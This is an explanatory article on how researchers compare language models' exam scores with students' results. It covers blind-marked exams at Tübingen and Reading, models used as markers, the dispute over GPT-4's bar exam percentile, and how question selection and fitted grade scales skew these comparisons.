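Bordt and von Luxburg dealt with both problems when they had ChatGPT take their algorithms exam at Tübingen in February 2023. They asked it for "short, precise answers" and gave it the exam's typesetting code, which included text descriptions of the figures. They copied its answers by hand onto the same sheets the students used, drawing any graph that ChatGPT had written as code, and slipped the paper into a stack of about 200.

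Ten teaching assistants, who didn't know about the experiment, marked all the exams in one room on one day. Each marked one of the ten exercises, so the same person judged ChatGPT's answer and every student's answer to it. An experimenter in the room saw no sign that anyone had noticed anything odd about ChatGPT's exam, although it had a jumble of characters where a graph should have been. The jumble received no points, but some students' answers made only slightly more sense.

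ChatGPT got 20.5 of 40 points, just above the pass mark of 20, while the students averaged 23.9. One of the assistants marking the exam had overlooked a partial mistake that should have lowered ChatGPT's score to exactly 20. The corrected score is better for judging whether ChatGPT deserved to pass, but 20.5 is fairer for comparing it with the students, because the assistants presumably overlooked some of the students' mistakes too.

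Bordt and von Luxburg later gave the same exam to GPT-4, which scored 24 points, about the student average. The marking followed the same scheme but wasn't blind, so they treat this result as an estimate. Generous marking can't explain all of the 3.5-point gain, though. GPT-4 got some of the harder multiple-choice questions right and found the shortest paths through a network, and such answers leave little room for judgement.

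Neither the Karlsruhe nor the Tübingen study shows how much marks change when the marker knows that a model wrote the answers. Testing this would require one group of lecturers to mark a model's answers knowing where they came from, and another group to mark handwritten copies of the same answers mixed in with students' papers.

### Invented students at Reading

Blind marking is easier when students type their answers. For *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students at the University of Reading in England. In summer 2023 they used these accounts to hand in 63 exam scripts written entirely by GPT-4, alongside 1,134 from real students. The markers saw no names and didn't know about the study.

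Students took these exams at home, with their course materials and the internet. They had two and a half hours to write four short answers of up to 200 words each, or eight hours to write one 1,500-word essay. GPT-4 did not follow length instructions accurately, so the researchers asked for 160 words to get about 200, and for 2,000 to get about 1,500. They removed stray reference lists and formatted the essays, but otherwise left the text alone and didn't discard any answers.

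| Module | Format | Student scripts | GPT-4 scripts | Flagged GPT-4 scripts | Chance that GPT-4 beats students (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year, module 1 | Short answers | 295 | 16 | 1 | Nearly 100 |
| First year, module 2 | Short answers | 294 | 16 | 2 | Nearly 100 |
| Second year, module 1 | Short answers | 253 | 14 | 1 | Nearly 100 |
| Second year, module 2 | Essay | 250 | 14 | 0 | Nearly 100 |
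| Third year | Essay | 42 | 3 | 0 | 19 |

Markers flagged only four of the 63 scripts, or 6%, for possible misconduct of any kind, and mentioned AI in two of those cases. They had guidance on what to look for, such as an answer that seemed too good for a timed exam, and nearly all of them knew students might be using ChatGPT. Some may have had suspicions they didn't report.

For the last column, the researchers randomly drew as many student scripts from each module as it had GPT-4 scripts, compared the two medians, and repeated this 100,000 times. They left out the four flagged scripts. GPT-4's typical advantage was just over five percentage points, or about half a British degree class, and in one first-year module it was close to a full class. 16% of the student scripts got a higher mark than the GPT-4 median for their module.

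GPT-4's marks in the third-year module were towards the bottom of the class. Scarfe and colleagues note that this would fit a weakness in abstract reasoning, but they are wary of concluding much from three scripts. Those scripts also have a large effect on the study's headline figure, an 83.4% chance of GPT-4 outperforming students, because it is roughly the plain average of the five modules and so gives each module equal weight.

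The student marks may not reflect unaided work, because students working at home could have used AI. Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some did. If AI raised those students' marks, GPT-4's lead over unaided students was larger than the study measured. But the researchers also suggest that some students may have made an AI answer worse by editing it.

The Reading results show that a model can beat most of a class even when markers don't know about it and its answers aren't longer than the students'. Newer models may be harder to spot. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, a person and a model each tried to convince an interrogator within five minutes that they were the human. But the interrogators were lay people, and a lecturer who has read 200 answers to the same question might notice more.

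### Models as markers

Dinh and colleagues also had three models mark the Karlsruhe answers, to see whether researchers could test later models without asking the lecturers again. GPT-4V was the best marker. In the most successful of 14 set-ups, its marks for whole exams correlated with the lecturers' marks at 0.948. For single questions, the best correlations were only a little above 0.7.

Much of this difference probably comes from averaging. Suppose a model's mark for each question is typically 20 percentage points away from the lecturer's, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are independent, the typical error in the average of 15 questions is 20/√15, or about 5 points. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Correlation doesn't reveal them either, since a marker who adds ten points to every paper still has a perfect correlation with the lecturer.

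GPT-4V's average marks were close to the lecturers' for most of the seven models, but it gave Qwen 6.6 points more and GPT-3.5 5.2 points more than the lecturers did. With GPT-4V as the marker, Qwen would have been 3.3 points behind the student average instead of 9.9. Even a marker whose marks correlate very highly with the lecturers' can therefore change a comparison with students considerably.

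GPT-4V was worst at marking Claude, the strongest of the seven models. On individual questions, its marks correlated with the lecturers' at 0.482 for Claude's answers and 0.812 for those of Llava, the weakest model. Without a sample solution, GPT-4V always ranked itself above Claude, whereas the lecturers put Claude slightly ahead. A marker that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution, so an older model could be a poor judge of a newer and better one.

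Dinh and colleagues recommend automatic marking only for testing new models, not for marking students. If researchers follow this advice, they will compare the marks that a language model gave the new models with the average marks that lecturers gave students, so the models and the students will again have different markers.

Models have since become much better at marking. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) used 32,534 students' answers to mock papers for GCSEs, the national exams that most pupils in England take at 16. Two qualified examiners had marked every answer independently. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which is 1 when marks are identical and 0 when agreement is no better than chance. It penalises disagreements by the square of their size, so a two-mark gap counts four times as much as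 a one-mark gap.

They compared two quantities:

model's agreement = ½ [QWK(model, examiner 1) + QWK(model, examiner 2)]

examiners' agreement = QWK(examiner 1, examiner 2)

| Subject | Best model | Model's agreement | Examiners' agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Sciences | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

A model can agree with two examiners better than they agree with each other by making smaller errors than they do, even if it has no deeper insight. Suppose an essay deserves 20 marks, and one examiner gives it 17 and the other 23. A model that gives it 20 is three marks away from each examiner, while they are six marks apart.

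The figures warrant caution because Fox and colleagues work for Medly AI, whose own mock exams supplied the answers, and because the English results come from only eight questions. The table also shows the best model in each subject, which slightly favours the models, although most models tested did about as well as a second examiner in mathematics and science. Some marked essays noticeably more harshly than the examiners did.

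Students wrote all the answers in this study, so it doesn't show whether models mark other models' work equally well. A model that marks short handwritten answers accurately could still give long, fluent answers too high a mark.

Agreement between examiners also matters for studies with human markers. Agreement of 0.65 in English means that a single examiner's mark for an essay is fairly uncertain, even with a published mark scheme. Averaging over a class removes most of that uncertainty from the students' average, but it remains in the mark of a model with only one script.

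### Whose average

Even with perfect marking, a model's lead over students depends on which students are in the average. Suppose 100 students sit an exam. Seventy pass with an average of 60%, and 30 fail with an average of 25%. The class average is 49.5%, so a model that scores 55% is 5.5 points above the class average but 5 points below the average of the students who passed.

It is correct to compare a model's score with either the class average or the average of the students who passed. The class average shows how the model compares with the people who took the exam, including those who barely studied. The average of those who passed is more useful for comparing the model with people who have learned the subject well enough to continue.

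The best-known dispute concerns GPT-4's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, and OpenAI placed this in the top 10% of test-takers without explaining how. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the score was near the 90th percentile on a chart from the February sitting of the Illinois bar exam.

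Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 repeaters and 284 first-timers took it. Martínez therefore estimated where the same GPT-4 score would fall among other groups.

| Comparison group | Whole exam (percentile) | Multiple choice (percentile) | Essays (percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February test-takers | About 90 | 95 | 69 |
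| July test-takers | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time test-takers | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| Those who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

The last row follows from the shares of first-timers who score below GPT-4's 298 (about 62%) and below 270, the usual pass mark (about 31%). The difference, about 31%, is the share who pass with a lower score than GPT-4's. Since 69% pass in total, GPT-4 outscores 31 of every 69 people who pass, or 45%. Martínez's summary gives about 48%, which matches the paper's estimate for a score of 300.

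These are estimates, because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles. Martínez assumed that scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and worked out its spread from pass rates in New York. The researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, the February group is a poor basis for a claim about test-takers in general.

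Exam scores can also depend on why people take the exam. Martínez points out that bar exam candidates gain little from scoring far above the pass mark. Some may therefore stop preparing once they expect to pass, and their scores may understate how well they could do.

The marking adds to the uncertainty. The lawyers who marked GPT-4's essays compared them with published examples of good answers. They did not use the official marking guide and did not report any training in bar exam marking. They also knew at first which essays were GPT-4's, although independent lawyers later marked some of the essays blind and gave scores at least as high. Martínez estimates that if the essay score was nine points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 42nd percentile of first-time test-takers to the 24th.

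### Three groups on one course

The students on a single course can differ too. *Results and implications for generative AI* (Hersh and Fultz Hollis, 2024) compared six models with 139 students on an online introduction to health informatics at Oregon Health & Science University. Thirty were graduate students, 85 were in continuing education and 24 were medical students. All had the same course material and took the same ten multiple-choice quizzes, but the final exam was optional for continuing education students, and medical students didn't have to take it. Only 51 students sat it, including 21 from continuing education who wanted academic credit.

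| Examinee | Quiz average (%) | Final exam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | 88 | 76 |
| Copilot | 88 | 85 |
| Gemini Pro | 85 | 91 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 85 | 88 |
| Mistral Large | 83 | 82 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 81 | 91 |
| Median graduate student | 83 | 85 |
| Median continuing education student | 79 | 82 |
| Median medical student | 79 | No exam |

On the quizzes, Claude 3 Opus scored below the median graduate student but above the median student in the other two groups. The graduate students had more reason to aim for high scores, because the quizzes counted for 30% of their letter grade, while most of the others took the course pass-fail. The graduate students may also have known more, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much each difference mattered.

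Hersh and Fultz Hollis conclude that all six models scored between the 50th and 75th percentiles of students. This is true of the quizzes but not of the final exam, where ChatGPT Plus scored 76%, which was the 25th percentile, and Gemini Pro and Claude both scored above the 75th. The students who chose to sit the exam were also probably more committed than the class as a whole.

The averages cover only the 139 students who completed the course. If weaker students were more likely to drop out, the averages are higher than they would have been for everyone who enrolled. The researchers acknowledge that some students may also have used AI, since they took the open-book exam online after ChatGPT was released.

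### Same exam, different questions

Researchers sometimes compare a model's score on part of an exam with the students' score on all of it. *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025) tested twenty models on multiple-choice questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, including the ENEM, a national exam that more than four million people took in 2024. All twenty models beat the student figures in languages, humanities and natural sciences. GPT-4.1 Nano, the weakest model, fell behind the student figures only in mathematics.

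Godoy removed every question that needed a picture, graph or map, although the students had to answer those questions too. Such questions have been hard for models. *Evaluating ChatGPT-4 Vision on Brazil's National Undergraduate Computer Science Exam* (2024) describes an earlier test on the ENEM in which a text-only version of GPT-4 received written descriptions of the pictures. It scored 81% on the 2022 exam and 91% on the 2023 exam, higher than the version given the pictures themselves. Removing the picture questions therefore probably raised the models' scores in Godoy's test, although the students might also have scored higher without them.

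The student figures are also probably from an earlier year's exam. Godoy took them from *Examining the Behavior of LLM Architectures*, which appeared in August 2024, and the ENEM normally takes place in November. The difference in year may not matter much for a model that scores close to 100%, but it could easily change the result for a model near the student average.

The earlier Brazilian researchers also compared the models' answers with those of different groups of students. They concluded that the models' answers didn't represent any group.

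In *LLMzSzŁ*, Jassem, Ciesiółka and colleagues (2025) tested models on almost 19,000 multiple-choice questions from Polish national exams. The published student averages also include open questions, which the models didn't answer, and this can affect the comparison. Jassem and colleagues acknowledge the difference in questions.

In the school-leaving exams, Mistral Large averaged 77.2% in biology, while students averaged 35.7%. In mathematics the figures were 43.8% and 32.4%. As on MMLU, guessing alone would earn about 25% on most of these multiple-choice questions. A common correction for this is

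corrected score = (score − 25) / 75

This correction lowers Mistral Large's mathematics score to about 25%, which is below the students' average. Its biology score falls only to about 70%, so a large lead remains. The correction isn't completely fair to the model, because the students' average includes some lucky guesses on their own multiple-choice questions. But it shows that the small lead in mathematics could come from the format alone.

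Changes in the open questions can also affect the comparison from year to year. The students' biology average fell from 43% in 2015 to 26% in 2023, while the models' scores rose over part of that time. Jassem and colleagues suggest that the open questions may have become harder, which would lower the students' average without affecting the models' scores.

For vocational exams, the "human" figure is the percentage of candidates who passed by scoring at least 50%, not their average score. In agriculture and forestry, 91.9% of candidates passed, while the best model averaged 58.8%. These figures don't show whether the candidates did better than the model. If every candidate had scored 55%, the pass rate would have been 100%, even though the model's average was higher than every candidate's score. For a proper comparison, researchers would need the candidates' average score or the percentage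 of exams that the model passed.

### Grades fitted to the class

The Karlsruhe lecturers fitted their grade scales to the class, so a student could pass with a low score. GPT-3.5 passed with an average of 32.8%. At Tübingen, where students needed half the points to pass, that average would have been a fail.

Because each exam has its own grading scale, average grades don't always follow average percentages. On the Karlsruhe questions in English without pictures, Mistral scored 48.0% and GPT-3.5 47.8%, but GPT-3.5 got the better average grade, 2.9 against 3.2. It must have done better in exams where an extra point improved the grade more.

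A fitted scale can also turn a difference in conditions into a difference in grades. Suppose a lecturer would set the pass mark at 40% for an exam with plenty of time. A tight time limit lowers every student's score by ten points, so the lecturer lowers every grade boundary by ten points, which puts the pass mark at 30%. The students get the grades they would have had with more time.

A model without a time limit loses no points from running out of time but still benefits from the lower grade boundaries. If it scores 35%, it now passes instead of failing.

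Students' practice on old papers can lower a model's grade. If practice raises every student's score by ten points and the lecturer raises the grade boundaries by the same amount, the students' grades stay the same, but a model that never saw the old papers gets a worse grade for the same answers.

Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting the model's points alongside the grade boundaries. They could also ask the lecturer to set a pass mark based on what a student should know, before seeing any results. The model's grade would then not depend on how well that year's class did.
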